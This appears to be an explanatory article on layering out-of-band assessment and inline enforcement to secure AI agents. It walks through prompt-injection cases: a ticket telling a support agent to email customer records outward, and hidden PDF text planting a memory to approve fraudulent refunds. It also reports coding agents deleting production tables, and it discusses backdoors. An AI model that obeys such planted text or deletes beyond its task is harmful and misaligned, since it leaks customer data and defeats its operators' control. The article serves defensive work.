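# Defence in depth for AI systems: combining out-of-band assessment with inline enforcement

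## What out-of-band assessment and inline enforcement are

Out-of-band assessment and inline enforcement are two kinds of control that organisations use to protect their AI systems. Out-of-band assessment examines a system from outside the path of its live requests, by reading its configuration, attacking it with test inputs or going through its logs. It produces reports of weaknesses but cannot itself stop a request. Inline enforcement uses a control in the path of a request or action to allow, change or block it before it takes effect.

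Defence in depth means using several different kinds of control together. Computing took the term from the military. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Defense in depth (computing)* traces the tactic to the armies of ancient Rome, which used successive lines of defence to wear down an attack. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the US National Security Agency with first applying it to computer networks. The US Department of Defense made it official policy in a document that requires layered protection for the department's information systems and networks.

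In a February 2000 brochure, the US Joint Staff compared the layers of defence to the ditches, walls and towers of a medieval castle. It added that using the same method on every barrier may fail against a variety of attacks, so the strengths of one safeguard should balance the weaknesses of another. Combining assessment with enforcement roughly meets this condition, because assessment can look widely but cannot stop anything, while enforcement can stop a request but checks only what passes through it. Layers can also interfere with each other. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, give the example of a filter that cleans incoming text and also removes safety instructions that a later check relied on.

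### Agents and the parts around them

An agent is an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions that, for example, query a database or send email. Kim and colleagues separate retrieval tools, which fetch information (a search, a file read), from execution tools, which change something (a file write, a sent email, a command on a server). Ordinary software mostly follows steps its developers wrote in advance, but an agent can work out its steps as it goes from whatever text it receives, so its operator cannot list beforehand everything it will do.

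Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. According to AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, an MCP server can offer tools, data for the model to use as context, or reusable prompt templates. To use a tool, the agent's software sends the server the tool's name and arguments. In the sample request that Model Context Protocol (2026) published for the specification of 28 July 2026, the tool's name ("search") appears in a header, while the search term appears only in the body. The list of tools can change over time. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, a server now specifies how long a client may treat its copy of the list as fresh. When the client fetches the list again, a tool may have new capabilities under the same name.

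Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an AI system reads, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives instructions and reading material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker can type the text directly into the agent's input. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it in a web page or document for the agent to retrieve, which requires no access to the agent. Kim and colleagues also describe tool poisoning, where the attacker plants the instructions in a tool's name or description.

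Three pieces of equipment come up again and again in defences against this.

- A gateway is a service through which an agent's model calls and tool calls pass, and where its operator can apply rules to them. It has no hold on calls that take another route. Complete mediation is the requirement that every relevant action pass through the control, with no way round it.
- A guardrail classifier is a model that scores inputs, outputs or actions as acceptable or not. Its verdicts are probabilistic: it will let some attacks through and stop some harmless requests, and an attacker can sometimes change the verdict by rewording.
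- A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a running program can reach. It does not try to judge what the model intends. If the sandbox has no route to the internet, a hijacked agent inside it has none either, so long as the sandbox itself is sound.

### A support agent with an email weakness

A hypothetical company has a customer-support agent that reads tickets, looks up customers' accounts in a database and emails them answers. Its tool calls go through a gateway. At first the email tool accepts only a ticket number and the text of the message, which it sends to the customer's address on file. Then the team that maintains the tool adds a recipient argument, because other departments want to write to suppliers. The gateway's rule permits the tool by name, and the name hasn't changed, so the support agent can now email any address.

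The agent can now leak customer data, even though no code has crashed and nobody has attacked anything. Suppose a ticket reads like a complaint about a late parcel but ends with an instruction to look up the hundred most recent customers and send their details to an outside mailbox. The agent may well refuse. If it does not, it already has permission to read the database and now has a way to send what it finds to a stranger.

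The old version of the tool was also vulnerable. A dishonest customer could have tried the same trick and received the list at his own address on file, but the address would have identified him. The update removes that deterrent and expands the possible recipients from the company's customers to anyone.

### Telling the two kinds of control apart

Network security made a similar distinction long before there were AI agents to protect. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an intrusion detection system as software that automates the search for signs of an attack in a computer system or network. An intrusion prevention system does the same and can also try to stop the attack.

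The difference depends largely on where the sensor sits. Traffic has to pass through an inline sensor, as it does through a firewall. A passive sensor analyzes a copy of the traffic, for instance from a mirroring port on a network switch, while the original continues on its way. NIST concludes that passive techniques typically give a sensor "no reliable way" to keep traffic from its destination. Some passive sensors can inject packets to break a connection, but NIST rates this as generally less effective than inline methods.

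The handbook is old, and NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it. Its argument about placement still holds up because it depends on where the original traffic goes and hardly at all on what the traffic contains. The parallel with AI systems is looser for out-of-band assessment. A passive sensor watches live traffic, but out-of-band assessment of an AI system also includes work that involves no live traffic, such as reading a list of permissions or running a test attack on a copy of the agent.

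For an AI system, it helps to ask three things about any control, and to ask them separately:

- Is it in the path of the request or action?
- Does it act before or after the effect?
- Can it block, or only report?

Inline enforcement is in the path, acts before the effect and can block. These properties don't always occur together. Administrators can usually switch off the prevention features of an intrusion prevention system, and Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, notes that they can usually do so for each type of alert. With those features off, the device is still in the path but only logs attacks. A gateway rule in log-only mode also logs without blocking.

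Timing also matters because one request to an agent can have several effects. Suppose the company filters the support agent's final reply to the customer. The filter is in the path and can withhold the reply. But if the agent used the email tool to send out the customer list two steps earlier, the filter acts too late to prevent the leak, which is the effect that matters here.

Some cases are mixed, with an out-of-band monitor triggering a block on later requests. NIST lists reconfiguring a firewall to shut the attacker out as one response available to a prevention system. HowToNetwork's *IDS vs IPS*, a training text, describes the same arrangement for a detection system, which cannot prevent the attack on its own but can instruct the firewall to block the traffic. At the invented company, a monitor might read copies of the gateway's logs, detect an email full of customer records on its way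 to an unfamiliar domain, and add a gateway rule against that domain. The first email still arrives, but later ones to the same domain are blocked. An attacker with a second domain can get another email through before that domain is blocked too. The monitor is best described as out-of-band and the rule it creates as inline, and the company has no protection during the delay between them.

Here is how some possible controls on the support agent come out:

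| Control | In the path? | Before or after the email leaves? | Block or report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly test of what the agent can do | No | Tied to no particular email | Report |
| Monitor that reads copies of gateway logs | No | After | Report |
| Gateway rule in log-only mode | Yes | Before | Report |
| Gateway rule that refuses unknown recipients | Yes | Before | Block |
| Filter on the agent's final reply | Yes, for the reply | After, if the email tool ran first | Block the reply only |
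| Log monitor that adds a gateway rule | Monitor no, rule yes | After for the first email, before for later ones | Report, then block |

The weekly test may well find the weakness a month before anybody exploits it, so it can be the earliest control, but the system handles each email without waiting for the test result.

AccuKnox's *AI Security Architecture*, the documentation of one commercial platform, describes both kinds of component. One reads event logs from cloud providers and checks them against policy. It works out-of-band, adds no delay to the model's answers and does not block. A separate "prompt firewall" inspects prompts and responses, and AccuKnox describes it as the only component in the request path. The platform also has a sandbox that limits what a model or agent may execute, read and open. AccuKnox uses "request path" only for prompts and responses, but the sandbox is also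 inline enforcement because it sits in the path of actions and can stop them.

Akamai describes a product that finds agents, checks their configuration and watches for attacks through read-only connections. Customers can add blocking for the agents they choose, through an AI gateway or the safeguards of the platform the agent runs on. The vendors' own accounts are good evidence of how they arrange these parts, but give no evidence of how many attacks the parts stop.

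"Out-of-band" has other meanings in computing that don't involve assessment or enforcement, and most of them concern the channel that carries a message. NIST's glossary entry *out of band* covers any information sent through a separate communications channel. The security control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-37 Mappings* applies the idea to the delivery of things like passwords and encryption keys, and its examples of out-of-band channels include the US Postal Service. In TechTarget's *out-of-band authentication*, the phrase means a login that needs a second confirmation through another channel, such as a text message. The Model Context Protocol project uses both "inline" and "out of band" in a draft extension for file transfers, where a small file travels inside the request and a large one goes to its destination separately.

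### Four functions and what passes between them

An organisation that combines the two kinds of control has four jobs: discovery, prioritisation, enforcement and audit. One team may do all four, and a small company may give them to one person.

Discovery, which is mostly out-of-band work, identifies the AI systems the organisation runs and where they are weak. It produces an inventory and a set of findings. Each finding records a weakness in a deployed system, with evidence, an owner and a status. For the support agent, the evidence could be a harmless test message that the agent sent to a mailbox outside the company.

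Prioritisation ranks the findings and makes sure that each has an owner who can act on it. For a serious finding, the owner is responsible for a permanent repair that removes the weakness itself, such as restoring the email tool's old restriction for the support agent. The people who run the gateway also get a request for an interim control, a temporary restriction that reduces the danger until the repair is in place.

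Enforcement applies the standing limits and any interim controls to live requests. Here the gateway could refuse every email from the support agent to addresses outside the customer database. A dishonest customer could still receive data at his own address, so the rule would reduce the danger but leave the finding open. Enforcement passes on a record of the rules in force and what they allowed and blocked. This record also helps discovery, since a string of refused emails to one strange domain suggests that someone else has found the weakness.

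Auditors check whether the controls and the repair do what their owners claim. Before anyone closes the finding, auditors ask for closure evidence, which is proof from a re-test that the weakness is gone across everything it affected. They can also calculate the exposure window, the time from when a weakness becomes reachable until a verified repair removes it. For the support agent, the window opens once the agent's software has fetched the new list of tools, which may be a little after the update but is before anyone records the finding. The window stays open while the gateway rule is in force, because an interim control reduces a weakness without removing it.

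Audit results feed back into discovery. Suppose the company restores the old restriction for the support agent, and a re-test shows that its emails again go only to the customer on the ticket. If the re-test also finds a second agent, in the returns department, that calls the updated email tool and can still write to anyone, the company keeps the finding open and adds the second agent to the inventory.

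## Deciding which checks run inline and which run outside the request path

The company needs both kinds of control to deal with the support agent's email weakness. Someone assessing the system out of band has to find that the gateway's rule no longer fits the tool, and a better inline rule has to check later emails.

### What each kind of control lacks

An assessment describes a system as it was on the day somebody examined it. If the company tests its agent on Mondays and the tool's maintainers add the recipient argument on a Tuesday, the latest report is wrong for six days, and nothing in it shows the error. Assessments of agents go out of date faster than those of most software. A user can connect a new model, tool or data source while an agent runs, without any new application or deployment, as Familusi, Manning and colleagues point out in *Six security outcomes for safely building,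 deploying and operating AI agents*, the white paper for the draft standard Agent Baseline. An inventory of deployments would not show such a change.

Inline enforcement works on the live request, so its information is current, but it only applies to requests that reach it. Aurelius and Vitruvius write in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* that teams running agents outside the managed platform bypass every control the paper's design pattern establishes. If a salesperson at the fictional company connects an agent on a laptop directly to the customer database, the gateway never receives the agent's calls.

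Even when a request reaches the gateway, the gateway often has to decide within milliseconds, and it may have little more than the tool's name and arguments to check. Some attacks look harmless on that information alone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a helpdesk agent with long-term memory. A customer complains about a missing refund and attaches a PDF receipt. Tiny text in the PDF tells the agent to memorise that it should approve a certain user's refunds above $500 without verification. The agent stores this and answers the ticket normally. Six weeks later it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Both sessions look routine in the logs, so a check confined to either one has little evidence of the attack. Somebody who audits the agent's memory across sessions could find the note.

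Enforcement also blocks only what its rules describe. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had switched off per-command approvals on their coding agents because the prompts interrupted their work. Their environments also held credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables on production systems. No data was lost, because both were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, but the controls didn't distinguish scratch tables from critical ones. A rule against that particular command would help only a little, because on another task the same agent might overwrite records or copy a credential elsewhere. The weakness is the combination of disabled approvals and production credentials, which an assessor can find before any agent runs a command.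 The account is anonymised, outsiders can't check it, and Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for a company that develops security technology for coding agents. It shows how the problem arises but doesn't show how common it is.

Assessment and enforcement complement each other most clearly when an agent's written limits differ from its actual ones. Keycard's *Agent Baseline* discusses an agent whose prompt ruled out internet access although its runtime could reach the public internet. Assessment can find this mismatch by comparing the prompt with the network configuration, and enforcement can then block the connection regardless of how the agent interprets its prompt.

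### What a second control is worth

It is tempting to turn this argument into a multiplication, where every added control shrinks the number of successful attacks by its own success rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) spells out the arithmetic: if several layers fail independently, the probability that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. The condition carries most of the weight. For two controls in series, A and B, the formula that holds in every case is:

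P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose a guardrail classifier misses 10% of attacks and a set of gateway rules misses 15%. If the rules also miss 15% of the attacks that get past the classifier, the two together miss 1.5% of all attacks. But the attacks that get past the classifier may be unusually good ones. If the rules miss 40% of those, the two together miss 4%. The rules could still miss 15% of attacks overall, so a company that tests each control separately would get the same results in both cases. To estimate how often the rules miss attacks that get past the classifier, it has to run the same attacks against both controls.

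*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on agents' actions, cites earlier work that gives some evidence of how large the overlap is in practice. That work compared seven checks in pairs using φ, a correlation coefficient that is 0 when two checks fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same cases. All fifteen pairs that could be measured had positive values, between 0.30 and 0.75.

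With miss rates of 10% and 15%, a φ of 0.30 gives a joint miss rate of 4.7%, and a φ of 0.75 gives 9.5%. The invented figure of 4% is therefore, if anything, too low. At a φ of 0.75, adding B would reduce the company's miss rate only from 10% to 9.5%, which hardly justifies using it.

The conversion is rough because those seven checks had their own miss rates. Only one was an LLM judge (a language model asked to allow or block an action), and none was a set of hand-written rules like the gateway's.

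*Evaluate the Stack* found the same pattern between LLM judges from different vendors. It also cites a result in which three judges had accuracies between 83.6% and 85.2%. These scores don't show how much the judges' errors overlap, because two judges that are each wrong 15% of the time could be wrong about the same cases or about entirely different ones.

### Why controls miss the same attacks

One cause is that some attacks are harder than others for every control to catch. In the earlier work that *Evaluate the Stack* cites, sorting the cases by difficulty removed almost all of the association. For example, suppose A misses 20 of 800 easy attacks and 80 of 200 hard ones, while B misses 50 of the easy attacks and 100 of the hard ones. Their overall miss rates are the same as before, 10% and 15%. If the two controls fail independently within each group, they both miss about one easy attack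 and 40 hard ones. About 41 attacks therefore get through, against the 15 that the overall rates predict, only because both controls miss a larger share of the hard attacks.

Software engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program separately in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson measured this and found that the versions did not fail independently, and Littlewood and Miller later modelled the coincident failures.

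A company can't make hard attacks easy to catch, but it can remove some other causes of checks failing together. If the guardrail classifier runs on the same model as the agent, wording that misleads one may well mislead the other. If one engineer writes both the gateway rules and the test attacks from a single list of known tricks, the tests will pass, but both the rules and the tests will miss any trick that isn't on the list. A gateway rule that allows only addresses in the customer database and an email filter that checks the same database will both accept an attacker who has opened an account. If one administrator's login can edit the gateway rules and switch off the log monitor, anyone who steals that login can defeat both.

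A route around the controls has the same effect, because every control on the main route misses the attacks that take it. If 5% of attacks take such a route and the two controls miss 4% of the rest, 8.8% get through overall. More than half of those bypassed both controls, so adding a third classifier at the gateway would stop fewer attacks than closing the route.

Attackers can use an assessment tool to compromise an inline control. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a Python package that Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP Attack day 6 Backdoors LiteLLM* calls an AI gateway. LiteLLM's maintainers ran Trivy, an open-source security scanner, in their build pipeline. Attackers compromised Trivy, obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and released two malicious versions, which stayed available for about three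 hours. According to Phoenix Security, one version ran a credential stealer whenever any Python process started, even if the process never used LiteLLM. A company could have installed a compromised gateway because of a scanner it didn't run. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at roughly 3.4 million a day, which indicates how far the attack could have spread but not how many installations it reached.

### Assessment is not a third factor

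Multiplying miss rates gives the chance that an attack gets past every control only if the controls are independent and each one can stop the attack. A weekly test can't stop an attack as it happens, so its miss rate shouldn't be multiplied with those of a classifier and a gateway.

Assessment changes the miss rates over time. Suppose the classifier and the gateway together miss 4% of attacks until a tool update opens a new way to leak data, after which they miss 30%. If an assessor finds the problem and the company restores the 4% rate after ten days, the average over 100 days is 6.6%, assuming that attacks arrive evenly. If nobody looks, the miss rate stays at 30%. Treating the assessment as a third layer that misses 20% of weaknesses would give 4% × 20% = 0.8%, which is lower than the actual rate on any of those days.

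Assessment by itself therefore does not lower the rate in the calculation, because a finding nobody reads leaves it at 30%. A test's contribution depends on how soon it runs after a change and how soon somebody acts on the result.

### Choosing a place for each check

Time limits which checks can run inline, but the time available varies more than people tend to assume. A customer in a chat window may put up with an extra second, while an emailed answer can wait several minutes, or until a person has looked at it. Familusi and colleagues note that each step of an agent already waits for the model and the tool, so a check that takes a few milliseconds will often go unnoticed.

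The information a check needs is often the tighter limit. An inline check can use only the request and whatever it can look up quickly. Judging whether a new version of a tool is safe may take a person two hours and require the code, the permissions and a list of everything else the agent can reach. The company can split this work by having a reviewer assess the tool out-of-band and record which version passed, so that the gateway only has to compare version records. Familusi and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement, in which the system checks the approval record whenever an agent loads a component and blocks anything unknown or changed until somebody has assessed it.

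Checks on irreversible actions belong inline wherever possible. The company can correct a clumsy answer later, but it can't recall an email full of customer data. OpenAI also advises stronger controls as the potential impact increases. When an accurate check needs too much time or information to run inline, a crude inline limit is still worth having. In Chu's refund example, a rule that sends every refund above $500 to a human reviewer would give the reviewer a chance to stop the fraud, even though the rule doesn't check memory or hidden text.

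Checks that compare many sessions mostly belong outside the request path. For example, forty tickets containing the same odd sentence suggest that someone is experimenting, though any one of them alone may mean nothing. An inline control can keep simple running totals, such as how many emails an agent has sent today, but investigating a pattern usually has to wait until the logs are available.

An inline check also does harm when it blocks a legitimate action. Suppose the support agent sends 2,000 emails a day and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them. That leaves 20 customers a day without a reply. If a real attack arrives once a week and the classifier catches it, staff will go through about 140 wrong blocks for each correct one. Chu describes a defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, and calls it impractical. According to Chu, most published evaluations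 omit the false-positive rate, so readers often can't tell from them whether a classifier is fit to run inline.

Sending every doubtful case to a person doesn't solve the problem either. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approval requests tire people until they click through them, and recommend reserving strong controls for the points where an agent's authority becomes consequential.

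Here are the criteria applied to eight checks on the support agent:

| Check | Time and information needed | Can the company undo the harm? | Compares many sessions? | Cost of a wrong block | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the recipient the customer on the ticket? | Milliseconds; the address on file | No | No | Low, with few honest exceptions | Inline |
| Does one lookup return many customers' records? | Milliseconds; the query result | Yes, until the data leaves | No | Low | Inline |
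| Does the email contain another customer's data? | About a second; the text and a classifier | No | No | Moderate: a late answer | Inline, with a person for doubtful cases |
| Has a tool changed since its approval? | Milliseconds; the approval record | Yes, before the agent uses it | No | Moderate: no tool until review | Inline, when the agent loads the tool |
| Is the changed tool safe alongside the others? | Hours; code and permissions | Yes, while the tool is on hold | No | None: it only reports | Out-of-band |
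| Can a planted instruction make the agent leak data? | Hours; a copy of the agent | Yes, with made-up customer data | No | None: it only reports | Out-of-band |
| Is somebody trying one trick in many tickets? | Days; several weeks of logs | Not for emails already sent | Yes | High: honest complaints can look alike | Out-of-band, then perhaps a new inline rule |
| Are the answers accurate and polite? | Minutes each; product knowledge | Mostly, with a correction | A sample | High: many good answers stopped | Out-of-band |

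The check for other customers' data is the hardest to place. The harm is permanent, which is a reason to block, but the classifier will sometimes be wrong. The recipient check reduces some of the risk by letting emails go only to the customer on the ticket. With that check in place, the company could let the classifier hold only the emails it scores as most suspicious and review a sample of the rest later.

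Inline checks can also run at different stages of the agent's work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places filters where the agent takes in material, verification where it plans, permission gates and sandboxes where it acts, anomaly detection where it reviews its results, and logging throughout. A strict block is easier to justify at the email tool than on incoming tickets, because a gate on the tool can compare the recipient with the customer, whereas blocking a ticket must be based on a prediction of what its text might lead to.

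### Where published defences run out

Chu's survey shows roughly what the available checks cover. It sorts 116 papers on a grid with seven rows for the parts of an agent system: the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, outside components, and governance. The four columns describe how long an attack takes to do harm. The first three cover attacks that finish within one model call, within one session, or across sessions. The fourth covers threats that aren't limited to any set of sessions, such as slow drift in behaviour or a dormant backdoor left by training.

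Seven of the 28 cells have no defence coverage, and six of those are in the two slowest columns, where a check on a single request is least likely to help. That supports doing some out-of-band work across sessions, but it won't fill every gap. Chu notes that monitoring an agent's behaviour can't reveal a dormant backdoor before its trigger fires. None of the ten benchmarks in the survey tests attacks from those two columns, so they can't measure whether a defence there works.

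The count is approximate because one person did the coding, the search left out most vendor and industry work, and a claim of coverage is enough for a cell to count as covered. Defences for the empty cells may therefore exist outside the survey's papers, and some filled cells may contain only weak ones. Chu finds documented attacks in three of the seven empty cells. That number looks low, because the survey also places papers on backdoored models in the slowest foundation-model cell, which has no defences but is not among the three.

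Chu also offers a formal argument for defending every layer. If a control reads only one kind of data, and an attack leaves that data unchanged, the control is no more likely to react than if there were no attack. This is true almost by definition, but real attacks tend to leave traces in several places. For example, a gateway that reads only tool calls may miss an instruction planted in a ticket, but if the agent obeys it and emails a stranger, the stranger's address appears in the email tool's arguments.

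### How Agent Baseline divides the work

Agent Baseline approaches coverage from the buyer's side. Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* presents it as the work of Docker, Snyk and Keycard, and as the minimum that a company's agent deployment should meet. The draft of July 2026 has 35 controls under six outcomes, and labels each control by type. The outcomes match the four functions of discovery, prioritisation, enforcement and audit only in part:

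| Outcome | What it requires | Controls by type | Nearest function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | An inventory of agents, their parts and their access | 6 record, 1 detection | Discovery |
| Constrain | Limits on what agents may load, run and reach | 4 enforcement | Enforcement |
| Authorize | Authority tied to an identity and a task | 4 enforcement, 4 decision, 1 evidence | Enforcement |
| Observe | Linked records of decisions and actions | 4 evidence, 2 detection | Audit and discovery |
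| Validate | Tests of agents, their parts and their output | 4 assurance | Discovery and audit |
| Respond | Ways to stop agents and quarantine components | 5 response | Enforcement, including interim controls |

All twelve enforcement and decision controls fall under Constrain and Authorize, so those two outcomes include most of the inline work. Respond and Validate also include some. One Respond control blocks unapproved changes to components, and would have applied to the support agent's email tool. One Validate control requires a check on high-impact or irreversible actions before they are final.

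The draft has no separate outcome for prioritisation. Its Discover outcome calls for an owner and a risk classification for each agent, but the draft does not say how to decide which of two weaknesses in the same agent to repair first. Snyk concedes that the drafters gave too little weight to sequencing, and that a coverage test is not a plan. Salomon and colleagues map their own scheme onto five of the outcomes and leave out Respond, because a standing weakness does not always involve unsafe activity that somebody has to stop. Unlike the draft, their scheme keeps a lasting record of each weakness, with an owner, a priority and a condition for closing it.

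All of these companies have security products or technology to promote. The draft is a useful list of questions to ask about a design, but it contains no evidence that companies with all 35 controls have fewer leaks.

### The price of more layers

Each added control takes money and staff time, and some slow the system. Chu reports that a defence checking new memories against several sources reduces throughput by about 15%. Wrong blocks also accumulate. Two inline controls that wrongly stop 1% and 2% of harmless emails will together stop between 2% and 3%. Controls can interfere with each other, as when the text filter removed safety instructions. They also create new things to protect. Familusi and colleagues point out that detailed logs can contain credentials and personal data, and the LiteLLM attack began with a tool that its maintainers ran for security.

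False confidence may be the worst of these problems, because it can lead a company to give an agent more access. The manager who calculates a miss rate of 1.5% might approve a connection he would have refused at 4%. Snyk describes a buyer who owns two agent-security products and reasonably believes the problem is handled, although neither product tests whether the agent behaves safely under attack.

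The objection is right about layers that nobody has measured against each other. Two classifiers with similar training might cost twice as much as one and stop hardly any more attacks. It is sensible to judge a control by how much it lowers the joint miss rate, and to drop it if the reduction is very small. This favours controls that use different information, such as a classifier that reads the text of an email and a rule that compares the email's recipient with the ticket.

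It also favours taking powers away, which can make a system simpler. Familusi and colleagues describe a coding agent that works in a restricted workspace with short-lived credentials for a single branch. The developer no longer has to approve each harmless command, because the agent can't reach anything outside the task. Before the update to the support agent's email tool, the company likewise needed no rule about recipients, so there was no risk of such a rule blocking an honest email to a customer.

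## Finding the AI systems in use and their weaknesses

Nobody can assess an agent they don't know about, so discovery starts with a list of an organisation's agents. An assessor can then work out what each agent can do, check its configuration and components, and attack a copy of it.

### Building the inventory

Shadow AI is the usual name for AI that staff adopt without approval. IT Masters Mag's *Riesgos de agentes de AI en ciberseguridad* reports an analysis that the research firm Gartner published on 30 September 2026. In it, 59% of the senior security professionals surveyed suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using agents without authorisation. Of those surveyed, 61% had seen agents at work inside business software that their organisation had approved, so a list of approved software isn't enough to identify the AI in use either.

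No single source covers everything. In the table, an endpoint is a device such as a laptop, and telemetry is the record of activity that devices and networks produce automatically.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogues of agent platforms | Registered agents, with their prompts and tools | Agents that developers build elsewhere |
| Identities and credentials | Service accounts, API keys and app authorisations | Agents that run under an employee's own login |
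| Network telemetry | Connections to known AI services | The program behind a connection; laptops on other networks; models that run locally |
| Endpoint telemetry | Programs, settings and connections on a device | Cloud agents; agents inside virtual machines; short runs between scans |
| Scans of cloud workloads | Code and settings on the disks of cloud machines | Laptops; outside services; whether the agent still runs |
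| Asking staff | What an agent is for and who relies on it | Agents that people forget or prefer not to mention |

Platform catalogues are the easiest place to start. Akamai reads the catalogues of Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, Salesforce Agentforce and other platforms. It notes that many agents that developers build from scripts and scheduled jobs never appear there, so it scans the disks of cloud workloads to find them.

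An uncatalogued agent still has to log in to the systems it uses. Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents* describes a product that looks for agents through their API keys, service accounts and access tokens. This works less well when an agent uses a person's login. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites a survey for the vendor Aembit in which 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity.

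In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) looked at what an agent leaves behind on a Windows laptop. A commercial coding agent left an installation record, settings, a history folder, a running process and a connection to its model's provider. A home-made agent, a short Python script, left only the connection and the command shell it had started, so an assessor has almost nothing to find once the script stops.

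A rule that flags any program that holds an internet connection and runs commands can also flag programs that don't use AI. Canale and Soulis tested two such rules on "behavioural twins", the same agent scripts connected to an ordinary web service in place of an AI model, and the rules flagged every twin. Their own detector also checks which service the program connects to. It flagged none of the twins and found all 12 test agents in most of its runs. This is a good result, but the test was small. The agents were synthetic, everything ran on one workstation, and the researchers had corrected the detector after seeing earlier results on the same cases.

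Timing was the detector's main weakness. An agent that connected only occasionally appeared in about one in three scans. If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance of finding the agent, eight scans would have a 96% chance of finding it at least once (1 − (2/3)⁸). But all eight would miss an agent that runs for ten seconds each night while the laptop's scanner is idle.

Asking people takes little effort and is the best way to learn what an agent is for. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes most unapproved technology to staff trying to get their job done rather than to deliberate rule-breaking. But Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI.

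The lists then need merging. At the fictional company, the support agent might appear in a platform catalogue as "Helpdesk", in the identity system as a service account, and in a cloud scan as a container. Somebody has to recognise these as one agent and give it one record with one owner.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

Capture-recapture can estimate how many agents an inventory has missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

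Suppose the company's software inventory lists 60 agents on staff laptops. A separate discovery tool, which recognises the running processes of known agents, finds 50, and 40 agents are on both lists. The company has seen 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different agents. The discovery tool found 40 of the inventory's 60, which is two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all agents, then its 50 are two-thirds of the total:

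N ≈ 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

About five agents would then be on neither list. With counts this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about six in either direction.

The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the two methods are independent, meaning that an agent found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. That assumption fails here because both methods work from lists of known products, so both find the popular coding assistants and miss the home-made scripts.

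Suppose the laptops hold 100 agents, of which 75 are commercial products and 25 are home-made. The inventory finds 80% of the products (60) and the discovery tool independently finds two-thirds of the products (50), so 40 products are on both lists. Neither method finds any home-made agents. These figures match the company's, so the formula again gives 75. It estimates only the number of agents that these methods can find, so the 25 home-made agents don't affect the result.

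A third method using different traces can expose the error. If a review of API keys turns up 20 agents and eight of them are on neither list, the company has now found 78 agents, already more than the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. If an agent has different names on the two lists and nobody matches them, the overlap shrinks. Five such mistakes would reduce it from 40 to 35, and the formula would give 86 instead of 75. Using methods that search different places also raises the estimate, because a laptop scan and a cloud scan will find few of the same agents however thorough they are. If both methods depend on the same product names, though, 75 is better treated as a minimum.

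### Mapping what each agent can do

An agent's effective authority is what it can actually do with its tools, credentials, network reach and approval settings combined. Each of these may look reasonable when someone reviews it alone. For the support agent after the email tool's update, a reviewer might find the following:

| Part | What the record describes | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Email tool | Answers the customer on the ticket | Accepts any recipient |
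| Database credential | Looks up the customer on the ticket | Can read every customer's record |
| Network reach | Calls only the gateway | The mail server behind the gateway delivers anywhere |
| Approval setting | A manager approves refunds | Nobody approves emails |

Together, the entries in the right-hand column mean that the agent can send any customer's data to anyone without a person seeing it first. If the agent's credential were limited to the customer on the ticket, a hijacked agent could still write to a stranger, but it would have only that customer's data to send.

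A tool's name is a poor guide to what it can do. Akamai gives the example of a tool that looks like a routine utility for cleaning up records but can delete customer data. A reviewer should therefore list the operations each tool can perform and the arguments it accepts, then check which of these the agent's credential permits.

Credentials often permit far more than the task requires. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* cites a report from the vendor Cyera in which people never used 96% of the permissions in their organisations. An employee may have had permission to delete a customer database for years but no reason to do it. An agent that inherits the account also gets that permission, and may use it on the first day if deletion seems to help with its task.

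Authority can also pass from one agent to another. Suppose the support agent can't issue refunds but can add notes to a ticket, and a second agent issues refunds based on those notes. An instruction planted with the support agent could then trigger a refund. In the Salt Labs survey that ITPro reports, 77% of respondents said their agents chain actions across other agents, tools and programming interfaces in sequences that no single team designed. The map therefore has to include what other systems do with an agent's output.

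### Checking configurations and components

The next step is to compare what is running with what was approved, which requires a list of each system's parts. Help Net Security's *AppViewX targets shadow AI risks with agent discovery and runtime enforcement* (2026) describes one form, an "AI bill of materials", which records each agent's models, tools, credentials, identities and skills. An assessor can check such a list for unapproved models, disabled safeguards, unnecessary permissions, and tools whose definitions have changed.

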